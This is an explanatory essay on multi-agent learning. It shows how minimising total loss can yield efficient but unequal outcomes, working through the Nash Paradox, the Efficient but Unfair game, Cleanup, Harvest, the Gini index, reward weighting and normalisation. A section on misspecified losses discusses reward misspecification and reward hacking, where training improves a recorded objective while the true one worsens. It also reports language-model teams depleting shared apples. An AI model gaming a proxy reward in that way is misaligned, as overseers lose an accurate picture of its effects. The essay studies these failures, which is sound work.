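# Efficient but unfair outcomes in multi-agent learning, and what inequity-averse objectives change

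## Why multi-agent learning minimises total loss

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared environment. In traffic control, a common example, the controller at each junction can learn to shorten its own queue, which may lengthen the queue at the next junction. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) sorts such problems by how the agents' interests relate. In cooperative settings, all agents receive the same reward. In adversarial settings, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive settings, such as the traffic example, the agents' interests only partly overlap. Questions of fairness arise mostly in mixed-motive settings.

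Each agent i picks an action x_i, and the joint action x is the list of all agents' actions. Agent i is trained to minimise a loss, f_i(x). (Much of the literature uses reward or utility instead, which is the loss with its sign reversed.) The loss depends on the whole joint action, but the agent controls only x_i, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from that mismatch.

In a game with many time steps, each agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent currently observes. The agent's return, which measures its success, is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor a little below 1. Game theorists call this a Markov game, in which the current state and the agents' joint action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent receives.

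### A game in which selfish learning fails

Suppose every agent simply lowers its own loss. If learning settles anywhere, the natural resting place is a Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent can lower its own loss by changing only its own action. Nothing in that definition promises that the outcome is any good. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, a paper on an algorithm that lets agents learn how much weight to put on one another's losses, give a two-agent game that makes the point about as sharply as possible. They call it the Nash Paradox:

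f_1 = x_1^2 + 1/(x_2^2 + k)

f_2 = x_2^2 + 1/(x_1^2 + k)

Each action lies between 0 and 1, and k is a small positive constant, here 0.1. Agent 1 cannot affect the second term of its own loss, which depends only on x_2. It can only reduce x_1^2, so its best action is 0 whatever agent 2 does. The same holds for agent 2. The only equilibrium is therefore (0, 0), where each agent loses 1/k = 10.

The total loss is the sum of the two agents' losses. With u = x_1^2, the part that depends on agent 1's action is u + 1/(u + k). This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when (u + k)^2 = 1, so u = 1 - k = 0.9. Agent 2's part is identical. Each agent then plays the square root of 0.9, about 0.95, and loses 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, compared with 10 when each minimises only its own loss.

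The losses for these two actions, with agent 1's loss first, are as follows.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 10, 10 | 1, 10.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 0.95 | 10.9, 1 | 1.9, 1.9 |

Whichever column agent 2 picks, playing 0 lowers agent 1's loss by 0.9 and raises agent 2's by 9. The equilibrium has the highest total loss of any joint action in the game. Gemp and colleagues show that this is true for every k below about 0.618.

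Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each action by small steps in the direction that lowers the agent's own loss. If both agents start at 0.95 and learn this way, each agent's loss climbs from 1.9 to 10, because each agent's step lowers its own loss by less than it raises the other's. Researchers have built "opponent shaping" methods for situations like this, in which an agent takes account of how its move will alter the other's next learning step. These methods also fail here. The slope of agent 2's loss in its own action is 2x_2, which does not depend on x_1, so agent 1 cannot influence where agent 2 goes. Gemp and colleagues attribute the outcome to the game rather than the learning, and that seems right. Competent learners will end up at (0, 0) as long as they minimise these two losses, so a different outcome requires different losses.

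### The price of anarchy

Total loss is the sum of all the agents' losses. The price of anarchy uses it to measure how much worse selfish behaviour can be for the group than perfect coordination. It is the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss, so a value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium minimises total loss.

In the Nash Paradox the equilibrium total is 20 and the lowest total is 3.8, so the price of anarchy is 20/3.8, or 10/1.9 per agent, about 5.3. (The appendix to *D3C* gives 1/k, which would be 10. That figure leaves out the division by 2 - k, the loss per agent at the optimum. The correct expression is 1/(k(2 - k)), and it still grows without limit as k shrinks to zero, so the appendix's conclusion survives.)

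Most games are less extreme. Gemp and colleagues also describe four drivers who split evenly over two routes and each take 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens between the routes, a driver always saves time by switching to it, whatever the others are doing. All four therefore switch, and each now takes 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, and the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

The ratio is meaningful only when losses are positive. It has no sensible value in the Efficient but Unfair game, another example from the same paper, where the total loss can fall indefinitely while one agent's loss keeps rising.

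### Minimising the sum

If separate losses lead to bad equilibria, the obvious fix is to give every agent the same loss, either the total or the average, which is minimised at the same point. The agents' objectives then no longer conflict, because an agent that lowers the total also lowers its own loss. Gemp and colleagues note that the price of anarchy becomes 1 if the total has a single local minimum. In the Nash Paradox, agent 1 would now weigh the 9 it imposes on agent 2 against the 0.9 it saves, and would play 0.95.

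Minimising total loss also guarantees a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome lowers one agent's loss without raising another's. The set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. If a joint action with the lowest possible total were not on the frontier, some other joint action would lower one agent's loss without raising anyone else's. That joint action would have a lower total, which is impossible. Much of this argument's appeal is that it doesn't require judging how one agent's loss compares with another's.

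In the Nash Paradox, minimising total loss also benefits both agents. The game is symmetric and only one joint action gives the lowest total, so that joint action must treat the agents alike. Each agent's loss falls from 10 to 1.9. Examples like this make the total look like an uncontroversial goal, and Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, describe utilitarian welfare as the dominant approach to multi-agent cooperation. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of utilities, so maximising it is the same as minimising total loss.

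But the total does not show how the loss is divided between agents. Losses of 1.9 and 1.9 have the same total as losses of 3.7 and 0.1, so an algorithm that minimises the total does not favour the first pair. Pareto-efficient outcomes can also be very unequal. In the Nash Paradox, if agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 plays 0, agent 2 loses about 0.91, its lowest possible loss in the game, while agent 1 loses 11, more than at the selfish equilibrium. The outcome is still efficient because any change would make agent 2 worse off. Xu and colleagues offer a human parallel in which a strict utilitarian might conclude that a healthy person ought to give a kidney to a stranger, because the life saved outweighs the donor's loss.

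Gemp and colleagues remark in passing that several agents minimising one loss are mathematically just components of a single agent. A single agent has no reason to care which of its components bears a loss, but who bears it may be what matters most to separate agents, or to the people they act for.

A shared reward also makes learning harder, because it credits each agent for things the others did. An agent can receive a high reward while doing nothing useful, so it is hard for the agent to learn which of its actions helped. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) say in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that this problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. In experiments, a group trained on the summed reward may therefore fall well short of the highest possible total.

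### Social dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest

The Nash Paradox is a social dilemma, a game in which individually sensible choices leave the group worse off. For two agents with two actions each, the standard definition uses four rewards. R is what each gets when both cooperate, P what each gets when both defect, T (temptation) what a lone defector gets, and S (sucker's payoff) what the lone cooperator gets. Xu and colleagues require mutual cooperation to be better than both mutual defection (R > P) and being exploited (R > S), and to give a higher total than one agent exploiting the other (2R > T + S). They also require a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Turning the losses in the table above into rewards gives T = -1, R = -1.9, P = -10 and S = -10.9. These values meet every condition and provide both motives, so the two-action version is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

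Real tasks rarely come down to a single choice between two actions, so Hughes and colleagues apply the same conditions to whole policies in a Markov game with N players. They compare the average return of cooperators and of defectors for each possible number of cooperators. They also add the intertemporal dilemma, where defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon and the damage comes later. They use an older division of social dilemmas into public goods, where an agent must give up some reward to provide a shared resource, and commons, where an agent has an incentive to use one up. Their two test environments, one of each kind, have become standard.

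*Cleanup* is the public goods game. Agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field fed by a river some distance away, and the river keeps filling with waste. Apples appear more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level none appear at all. In the original version, an episode starts just past that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning itself earns nothing, and an agent at the river cannot eat apples in the field. An agent therefore earns the most by staying in the field while others clean.

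*Harvest* is the commons game. Apples again earn 1 each, but they grow back at a rate that depends on how many uneaten apples are nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are nearby, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and zero if there are none. A patch picked bare therefore stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent does best in the short run by picking fast, even though the group does best when its members leave enough apples unpicked.

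In both games, agents can also fine one another. The agent that fines loses 1 point and its target loses 50. Details vary between studies, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Hughes and colleagues used five agents, Kim and Sycara four, and Xu and colleagues seven. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a harder version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. In the version of Harvest used in *Gossip Agents* (2026), an agent can temporarily remove another from play instead of fining it. That paper summarises earlier work which found that agents in such a game eventually learn to preserve the apples by keeping competitors out of the field.

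These dilemmas persist in more capable systems. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on variants of both games with some of the rules hidden. In teams of five copies of the same model, the agents often worked out the hidden rules and improved their scores. But in the Cleanup variant fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and in the Harvest variant every team eventually exhausted the apples. In teams that mixed different models, a single cooperative agent could keep the river clean, though this lowered its own return. The model rankings are uncertain because the study sampled only three configurations per game, but the Harvest failure was the same for every team.

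Cleanup also shows why the good result in the Nash Paradox does not generalise. The rules are the same for every agent, but the agents don't all have to do the same thing to achieve the best total. Somebody has to clean, and it may be most efficient for the same agents to do it all the time. When Gemp and colleagues trained five agents directly on total welfare, three always ended up eating apples while the other two cleaned the river.

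### Measuring inequality with the Gini index

To say how unequal such an outcome is, most of these studies use the Gini index, borrowed from the economics of income. If c_i is the number of apples agent i eats and there are N agents, then

Gini = (sum of |c_i - c_j| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N × total apples)

Suppose three of five agents eat 10 apples each and the other two, who clean, eat none. Each of the six pairs of one eater and one cleaner differs by 10 apples, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, so the differences add up to 12 × 10 = 120. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 30 = 300, which gives an index of 0.4. The index would be 0 if everyone ate 6 apples, and 0.8, the maximum for five agents, if one agent ate all 30. For N agents the maximum is (N - 1)/N, which approaches 1 only in large groups.

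That ceiling matters when reading small experiments. Kim and Sycara trained four agents on the collective return in Cleanup and measured a Gini index of 0.558, out of a maximum of 0.75. One agent monopolised the apples and another spent most of its time cleaning. Kim and Sycara had deliberately started two of the agents near the waste, which makes a lopsided result more likely. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents on total welfare and found that only two learned to harvest, with an index near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86. These seven agents also ate few apples overall, so the run is better evidence that training on total welfare can produce inequality than that maximising total welfare requires it.

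A low Gini index does not by itself show that an outcome is good. The two outcomes that matter in the Nash Paradox, 10 each and 1.9 each, are both perfectly equal. In Kim and Sycara's Harvest, agents trained only on their own returns had a lower index (0.136) than agents trained on the collective return (0.182), but they performed poorly. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues report an equality score, defined as 1 minus the Gini index, alongside the collective return.

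## How minimising total loss can sacrifice one agent

The unequal results in Cleanup leave some doubt about their cause, because the agents may simply have learned badly. The Efficient but Unfair game from Gemp and colleagues removes the doubt, since anyone can solve it with a pencil:

f_1 = x_1^2

f_2 = x_2^2 - 1.1 x_1^2

Both actions can be any real number. Agent 1's loss rises as its action moves away from 0 in either direction, and agent 2's loss falls by 1.1 for every unit that agent 1's loss rises. Agent 2's action affects only its own loss, which is higher for any value other than 0.

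If each agent minimises its own loss, both play 0 and both have zero loss. This is the only Nash equilibrium. Unlike the equilibrium of the Nash Paradox, it is also Pareto-efficient, because agent 1 already has its lowest possible loss and agent 2 can improve only if agent 1 does worse.

Now add the two losses. With u = x_1^2, the total is

f_1 + f_2 = x_2^2 - 0.1u

The best x_2 is still 0, but no joint action minimises the total loss, because increasing u always lowers it. Gemp and colleagues write the solution as x_1 at plus or minus infinity and x_2 at 0, where agent 1's loss is infinite and agent 2's is negative infinity. Each time the total falls by 1, agent 1's loss rises by 10 and agent 2's falls by 11.

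Requiring Pareto efficiency doesn't prevent this either, because every outcome with x_2 = 0 is efficient, whether the losses are 0 and 0 or 10,000 and -11,000.

Minimising the total would be a sensible goal if agent 2 could compensate agent 1. At x_1 = 10 the losses are 100 and -110, so a payment of 105 from agent 2 to agent 1 would leave each with a loss of -5, which both would prefer to the equilibrium. But the game has no payments, so agent 1 bears the full loss of 100.

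### What gradient descent does

When each agent follows the slope of its own loss, the actions change at the rates dx_1/dt = -2x_1 and dx_2/dt = -2x_2, so both shrink to 0. When both agents follow the slope of the total, the rates are

dx_1/dt = 0.2 x_1

dx_2/dt = -2 x_2

Agent 2's rate is the same as before, but agent 1's has changed sign. Agent 1's action now grows as x_1(t) = x_1(0) e^(0.2t), increasing tenfold every 11.5 units of time. If the agents start at x_1 = 0.01 and x_2 = 0, their losses change as follows.

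| Time | x_1 | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | -0.00011 | -0.00001 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | -1.1 | -0.1 |
| 34.5 | 10 | 100 | -110 | -10 |
| 46 | 100 | 10,000 | -11,000 | -1,000 |

The total loss has a saddle point at (0, 0), where the slope is zero but the loss rises if x_2 moves and falls if x_1 moves. If the agents start with x_1 at exactly 0, x_1 stays at 0, but any other start leads away from (0, 0).

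The total loss can be misleading early in such a run. Suppose x_2 starts at 1 instead of 0. The total drops from about 1 to nearly 0 within two units of time as agent 2 corrects its action, then stays within 0.001 of zero until about time 11. Although x_1 grows the whole time, anyone watching only the total could reasonably conclude that training had finished with both agents at zero loss.

The escape from the saddle follows from a general result. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves it for smooth functions whose saddle points all have at least one direction of downward curvature. From a random start, and with small enough steps, gradient descent on such a function reaches a local minimum or goes to minus infinity with probability 1. The total loss in Efficient but Unfair has no local minimum, so it goes to minus infinity.

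Updating the agents in turn doesn't prevent the escape either. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) extends the escape result to a method that updates one randomly chosen variable at each step, much as agents might if they learned one at a time. In Efficient but Unfair, with a step size of 0.1, each of agent 1's updates multiplies x_1 by 1.02, whatever agent 2 does in between.

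Agent 2 does not cause this outcome. If agent 2 minimises the total loss while agent 1 minimises its own, both still end at 0. If agent 1 minimises the total while agent 2 is selfish, x_1 grows exactly as in the table. The word "sacrifice" fits because agent 1 takes on the loss through its own learning, as a result of being assigned the total loss to minimise.

### The exchange rate between the agents' losses

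The cause is easier to see on a plot with agent 1's loss on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis. With x_2 = 0, the attainable outcomes are the points (u, -1.1u), which form a straight line running down and to the right from the origin. Any other x_2 gives a point directly above that line, so the line is the Pareto frontier. Its steepness is the exchange rate, which is how much agent 2's loss falls for each unit of loss agent 1 takes on, and here it is 1.1 everywhere.

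Outcomes with the same total loss also lie on straight lines, which fall by 1 for each unit to the right. The frontier is straight and steeper than these lines, so the total loss keeps falling as you move right along it and is lowest at the right end.

Unequal weights tilt the lines. Suppose both agents minimise w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2, where both weights are positive. With x_2 = 0 this equals

(w_1 - 1.1 w_2) u

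and everything depends on the sign of the bracket. If w_1/w_2 is below 1.1, the weighted sum falls without limit as u grows. If the ratio is exactly 1.1, every u gives the same value. If it is above 1.1, the minimum is at u = 0. The ordinary total has a ratio of 1, which is on the wrong side by a small margin.

No choice of weights singles out a moderate outcome. A designer might want agent 1 to accept a loss of 1 so that agent 2 can gain 1.1, and go no further. If agent 1's weight is 1.11 times agent 2's, agent 1 gives up nothing. At 1.09 times, its losses grow without limit, because the frontier in *Efficient but Unfair* has only one end, the origin. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through a bounded example of the same problem, where the frontier is a straight line with two ends. All the points tie at one exceptional pair of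 weights, and no weights single out a point between the ends.

*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns more generally that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions, which makes them risky for anyone who doesn't know the shape of the frontier in advance. People rarely know this shape in multi-agent learning, because the agents discover the attainable outcomes only by training.

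The threshold also makes the outcome sensitive to the units in which losses are measured. If the coefficient in agent 2's loss had been 0.9 instead of 1.1, the total would have been x_2^2 + 0.1u and both agents would have ended at zero. An error of about 20 per cent in measuring one agent's loss could therefore change the outcome from no sacrifice to an unlimited one.

### Finite but unequal outcomes

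Limiting the agents' actions keeps their losses finite, but minimising the total can still sacrifice one agent. Suppose agent 1's action x_1 has to stay between -M and M. The total loss is then lowest at x_1 = M or x_1 = -M, where the two agents' losses are M^2 and -1.1M^2. These are 1 and -1.1 when M = 1, and 100 and -110 when M = 10. Gradient descent moves x_1 to one of these limits and keeps it there.

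The cap makes the answer finite but no fairer. Agent 1 still suffers the largest loss possible in the game. The gap between the agents' losses is 2.1M^2, which is 21 times the improvement in total loss, and its size depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of cap.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives a small example with the same structure. In a bandit problem, a team repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with different average payoffs for each member. The example has three agents and two arms. Agents 1 and 2 prefer the first arm, which has a total utility of 2, and agent 3 prefers the second, which has a total utility of 1. If the team chooses the first arm with probability p, the expected total is 1 + p. This is another straight line, so although nothing diverges in this problem, the total is still highest at an extreme, where the team always chooses the first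 arm and never the one that agent 3 prefers. Choosing each arm half the time would give every agent 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The paper proposes letting each agent decide a third of the probability, in which case the team chooses the first arm two-thirds of the time and the total is about 1.67.

A curved frontier behaves better. Suppose agent 2 benefits less and less from each further unit that agent 1 takes on:

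f_2 = x_2^2 - 3 ln(1 + u)

With x_2 = 0, the total loss is u - 3 ln(1 + u). Its slope in u is 1 - 3/(1 + u), which is zero at u = 2. There, agent 1's loss is 2 and agent 2's is -3 ln 3, or about -3.3, for a total of about -1.3. The exchange rate, agent 2's gain per unit of agent 1's loss, is now 3/(1 + u). It falls from 3 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 2. Beyond that, agent 1 would lose more than agent 2 gained.

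The origin is still a saddle point in this version. x_1 initially grows much faster than before, at a rate of about 4x_1, but then slows and stops at the square root of 2, about 1.41. The weights also now have a gradual effect. Setting the exchange rate equal to w_1/w_2 gives u = 3w_2/w_1 - 1, as long as that is positive. The table compares the two versions.

| w_1/w_2 | Agent 1's loss, original game | Agent 1's loss, diminishing benefit |
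|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | grows without limit | 5 |
| 1 (the plain total) | grows without limit | 2 |
| 1.1 | any value | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 |

If the total loss has no minimum, something is wrong with the objective or the limits on the actions, regardless of one's views on fairness. A finite but unequal minimum, such as the one at u = 2, is a different problem because the mathematics is sound. Whether agent 1 should lose 2 so that agent 2 can gain 3.3 is a question about values, and the answer may well be yes.

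### Three pursuers and one capturer

Real environments have limits, so trained agents will not show infinite losses, but they can settle on very unequal arrangements. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021; presented at AAAI 2022) describes an early case. Three pursuers chase one evader across a plane. At each step, every pursuer picks a direction and moves at its maximum speed, while the evader follows a fixed rule for moving away from them. The reward is 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step.

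Grupen and colleagues kept the evader's speed at 1.0 throughout. Over 125,000 training episodes, they lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4, so a task that a single pursuer could manage became one that needed teamwork. They then tested the trained policies at fixed pursuer speeds, with 100 runs for each of five random seeds.

The experiment compared two reward schemes. Under individual reward, only the pursuer that made the capture earned a reward. Under mutual reward, each pursuer received the sum of all three pursuers' rewards. The mutual scheme was far more effective. Its teams maintained their capture rate until the pursuers were down to half the evader's speed, whereas the individually rewarded teams got rapidly worse once they lost their speed advantage.

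But in the successful teams, one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it. The three pursuers were identical by design, and that pursuer's role emerged during training, much as a fixed division of labour did in Cleanup.

To measure this, Grupen and colleagues used the mutual information between the rewards and the agents' identities, which is how much the rewards reveal about which agent is which. It is zero when captures are spread evenly. With three pursuers, it reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits when one of them makes every capture. Like the Gini index, the measure also gives a good score when every agent fails. Below a speed of about 0.9, the mutual-reward teams scored as fairer, but Grupen and colleagues attributed this to the falling number of captures.

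The sacrifice was milder than agent 1's in Efficient but Unfair. Under mutual reward, all three pursuers received the same amount, so none was worse off by the reward they trained on. The inequality was in who made the captures, which makes outcomes unequal only if a capture is worth something to the agent that makes it. Individual reward did not guarantee fairness either. Between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6, the individually rewarded teams also came to depend on one capturer, because pursuers that never succeeded had nothing to learn from and gradually lost the ability to chase.

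Grupen and colleagues' remedy, Fairness through Equivariance (Fair-E), gives all the pursuers the same policy parameters, so that swapping two pursuers' positions swaps their actions. They prove that this makes rewards independent of identity, provided the agents are identical and equally likely to start in any position. Captures became much more evenly distributed among the pursuers. But when pursuer speed dropped below 0.9, the success rate fell far faster than it did without the constraint, because identical policies rule out the fixed roles that slow pursuers need.

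A softer version, Fair-ER, lets the policies differ but penalises each pursuer for heading in a different direction from its teammates. With a penalty weight between 0.1 and 0.5, teams kept succeeding down to a speed of about 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. With a weight of 1.0, they did worse than under Fair-E. Across the range of weights, fairness barely reduced success until the speed fell to 0.8, and then reduced it sharply. The weight has to suit the task, and Grupen and colleagues had to tune it by hand.

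More recent methods tend to change the objective instead of the policies. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives less weight to an agent's gains as that agent's expected return rises, so another capture by an agent that already captures regularly would add less to the objective than a teammate's first capture.

Fair-E's guarantee does not cover Efficient but Unfair, where the two agents have different losses, but forcing them to act alike happens to work anyway. If both play x, the total loss is x^2 - 0.1x^2 = 0.9x^2, which is lowest at 0, where neither agent loses anything. This works only because agent 2's action adds enough to its own loss. If the action added only 0.05x_2^2, the total would be -0.05x^2, the two agents would move away from 0 together, and agent 1's loss would again grow without limit.

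## What a wrongly specified loss creates or hides

The infinite sacrifice in Efficient but Unfair could be the result of a mistake. Gemp and colleagues point out that agent 1's true loss might be 2x_1^2, in which case whoever wrote down the game left out the 2. With u = x_1^2 as before, the true total is

x_2^2 + 2u - 1.1u = x_2^2 + 0.9u

This is lowest when both agents play 0, so minimising the true total sacrifices nobody.

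### A loss entered too small

Agents trained on the wrong loss still minimise x_2^2 - 0.1u, so they increase u. With x_2 = 0, the recorded and true losses are as follows.

| u | Agent 1, recorded | Agent 1, true | Agent 2 | Recorded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | -1.1 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | -11 | -1 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | -110 | -10 | 90 |

Each time the recorded total loss falls by 1, the true total loss rises by 9, so the training curve shows steady improvement while the group gets worse off. Agent 2 could not now compensate agent 1 with a side payment, because at u = 100 agent 1 would need more than 200 and agent 2 has gained only 110.

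*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as a training reward that fails to rank outcomes as the true objective does. The recorded total fits this definition because it ranks u = 100 above u = 0. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues, under which this error would count as misweighting, where the objective contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions.

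The error can also be hard to notice early. In the earlier run that starts with x_2 at 1, both totals fall at first. The true total reaches its lowest point after about 2.6 units of time and then starts to rise, while the recorded total keeps falling.

Doubling agent 1's loss makes the total wrong but does not change which outcomes agent 1 prefers. The Nash equilibrium and the set of efficient joint actions therefore stay the same, so checking for Pareto efficiency would not reveal the error.

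Diminishing benefits limit the damage but don't remove it. When agent 2's loss is x_2^2 - 3 ln(1 + u), training on the wrong loss stops at u = 2, where the true total loss is about 0.7. The agents would do better by doing nothing, which gives a total of zero. The true total is lowest at u = 0.5, where it is about -0.2.

### A loss entered too large

Gemp and colleagues discuss only the case where the designer enters too small a loss, but their example can be extended to the opposite error. Suppose agent 1's true loss is u, but the designer enters 2u. The agents then minimise x_2^2 + 0.9u and settle at zero, although the true total, x_2^2 - 0.1u, would keep falling if u increased.

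This error is harder to detect because training converges and both agents have zero loss. The recorded losses are also correct, since twice zero is zero. Only a trial with x_1 away from 0 could reveal the mistake.

Whether the mistake does harm depends on what one wants. If agent 1's action has to stay between -10 and 10, the group fails to reach a total loss of -10, and agent 2 misses a gain of 110. Someone who objects to sacrificing agent 1 may well prefer the mistaken result, but the designer never learns that there was a choice.

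Both errors are cases of a more general pattern. If agent 1's loss is ku, where k is no longer the constant in the Nash Paradox, the outcome flips at k = 1.1, the same threshold as for the weights. Suppose the true value is 1.11 and the designer enters 1.09, an error of less than 2 per cent. With the same limits on x_1, training ends at u = 100, where agent 1's true loss is 111 and agent 2 gains 110. The true total loss is only 1 above its minimum. Near the threshold, a small error in k adds very little to the group's total loss but can add a great deal to one agent's loss.

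### Why a sum needs common units

Doubling the loss of a single agent doesn't change which action is best, but with two agents, doubling one agent's loss doubles its weight in the total. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes more broadly that single-agent learning is free of the normative questions that dominate the multi-agent case, and that a designer can settle such a question "without saying so". A designer can easily do this by choosing the units in which each agent's loss is measured.

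Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, treats this as the problem of interpersonal comparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 framework for specifying how far one can change the numbers without changing the information in them. If each person has a separate scale, one can multiply each person's numbers by a different positive constant. Losses of u and 2u then carry the same information but lead to opposite answers in Efficient but Unfair, so the total is meaningless.

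If all agents' losses share a unit, changing that unit multiplies every loss by the same number and doesn't affect how the total ranks outcomes. The total doesn't require a common zero either, because adding 1,000 to agent 2's loss in every outcome adds 1,000 to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Objectives that favour the worse off do need a common zero, because they compare levels of loss between agents.

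A different formula cannot make up for the lack of a common unit of welfare. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies when each person's welfare is measured on its own scale. With three or more outcomes, no rule for ranking them satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, which include respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result.

What could serve as a common unit depends on what the losses represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are easier to justify for resources than for private experience. Traffic delay can be measured in minutes for every vehicle, but a minute matters more to an ambulance than to a delivery van.

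Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either, because the same beliefs can give opposite answers depending on whose units are used. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. In agent 2's units, agent 1 loses an average of 1.25 for every 1.1 that agent 2 gains, so u should be 0. But in agent 1's units, agent 2 gains either 2.2 or 0.55 for each unit agent 1 loses, which averages 1.375, so u should grow without limit.

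### Normalisation and clipping

Programmers often rescale rewards to make learning more stable. This is harmless if they multiply the total loss by a positive constant, but rescaling each agent's loss separately before summing changes how much weight each agent gets in the total.

*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026), a paper on learning rules that aim for the highest total utility, assumes "without loss of generality" that every player's utility lies between 0 and 1, and then adds the utilities. This is harmless if every player's utility is divided by the same number, but using a different divisor for each player changes how much each one's utility counts in the total.

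Efficient but Unfair shows how much difference this can make. Let both actions range from -M to M. Agent 1's loss runs from 0 to M^2, and agent 2's runs from -1.1M^2 to M^2, a range of 2.1M^2. Dividing each loss by its own range and adding gives, with x_2 = 0,

(1 - 1.1/2.1) u/M^2

The bracket is about 0.48, so the minimum is now at zero. If agent 2 gained 1,000 for every unit agent 1 lost, the bracket would be 1 - 1000/1001, which is still positive. No exchange rate, however favourable, would move the minimum of this normalised total away from zero sacrifice. The total is also the same whether agent 1's loss is u or 2u, because dividing by the range removes the 2.

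Dividing by the standard deviation, which is more common, has a similar effect. If the two actions vary independently during training, the standard deviation of agent 2's loss is at least 1.1 times that of agent 1's. The normalised total is therefore lowest at u = 0, or doesn't change with u if x_2 never varies.

The same problem can arise in training with several reward components. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) warns that dividing each component by its own standard deviation changes its effective weight and can alter which behaviour ranks higher. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids this by dividing all components by one shared number, which preserves their ratios.

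Leaving rewards at their original scales can also favor some over others. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a language model on two reward signals, one of which dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten purely because of its scale. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gives each type of robot its own reward scale, so that robots with larger rewards don't dominate the training of a shared model. This is sensible when the aim is to learn equally well from every robot, but when the rewards stand for competing interests, the same rescaling determines whose interests count for more.

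Clipping, which replaces any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself, can cause problems even when the designer has entered every loss correctly. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) normalises each reward component and then clips it. Suppose a designer clips both agents' losses at 10 in either direction, and agent 1's loss is correctly 2u. Once u passes 5, further harm to agent 1 no longer raises the clipped total, but agent 2's gain keeps lowering it until u is about 9.1. If the agents start at u = 6, minimising the clipped total therefore pushes u up to about 9.1, where the clipped total is zero and the true total is about 8.2.

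Rescaling every agent's reward by the same factor doesn't change the weights, but it can disrupt methods that contain fixed amounts. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) changed all agents' rewards together during training, using four different schedules. Selfish learners were unaffected because their returns were normalised. MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens worth a fixed 1 point, lost cooperation in all but one combination of game and schedule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they used, the token has to be worth at least 1 to secure cooperation, or at least 10 if all rewards are ten times larger.

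Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, bases its incentives on differences between agents' rewards, so the incentives grow and shrink with the rewards. It maintained cooperation under three of the four rescaling schedules and recovered from occasional dips under the fourth. The tests rescaled every agent's rewards in the same way, so the results do not cover an error in one agent's scale. DRIVE subtracts one agent's reward from another's, so it needs rewards in common units, as a sum of rewards does.

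### The incentive to exaggerate

Suppose a different company owns each agent and reports its losses. Agent 1's owner can avoid the sacrifice by reporting 2u instead of u. Agent 2's owner can respond by doubling its reported gain to 2.2u, which restores the sacrifice. If the largest coefficient anyone can report is 10, both may end up reporting it. The reported losses are then 10u and -10u, which cancel for every u and no longer reflect the true stakes.

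D3C is vulnerable to false reports because each agent broadcasts its reward and the others mix it into the reward they learn from. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in DRIVE, where a false report can impose unjustified penalties on other agents.

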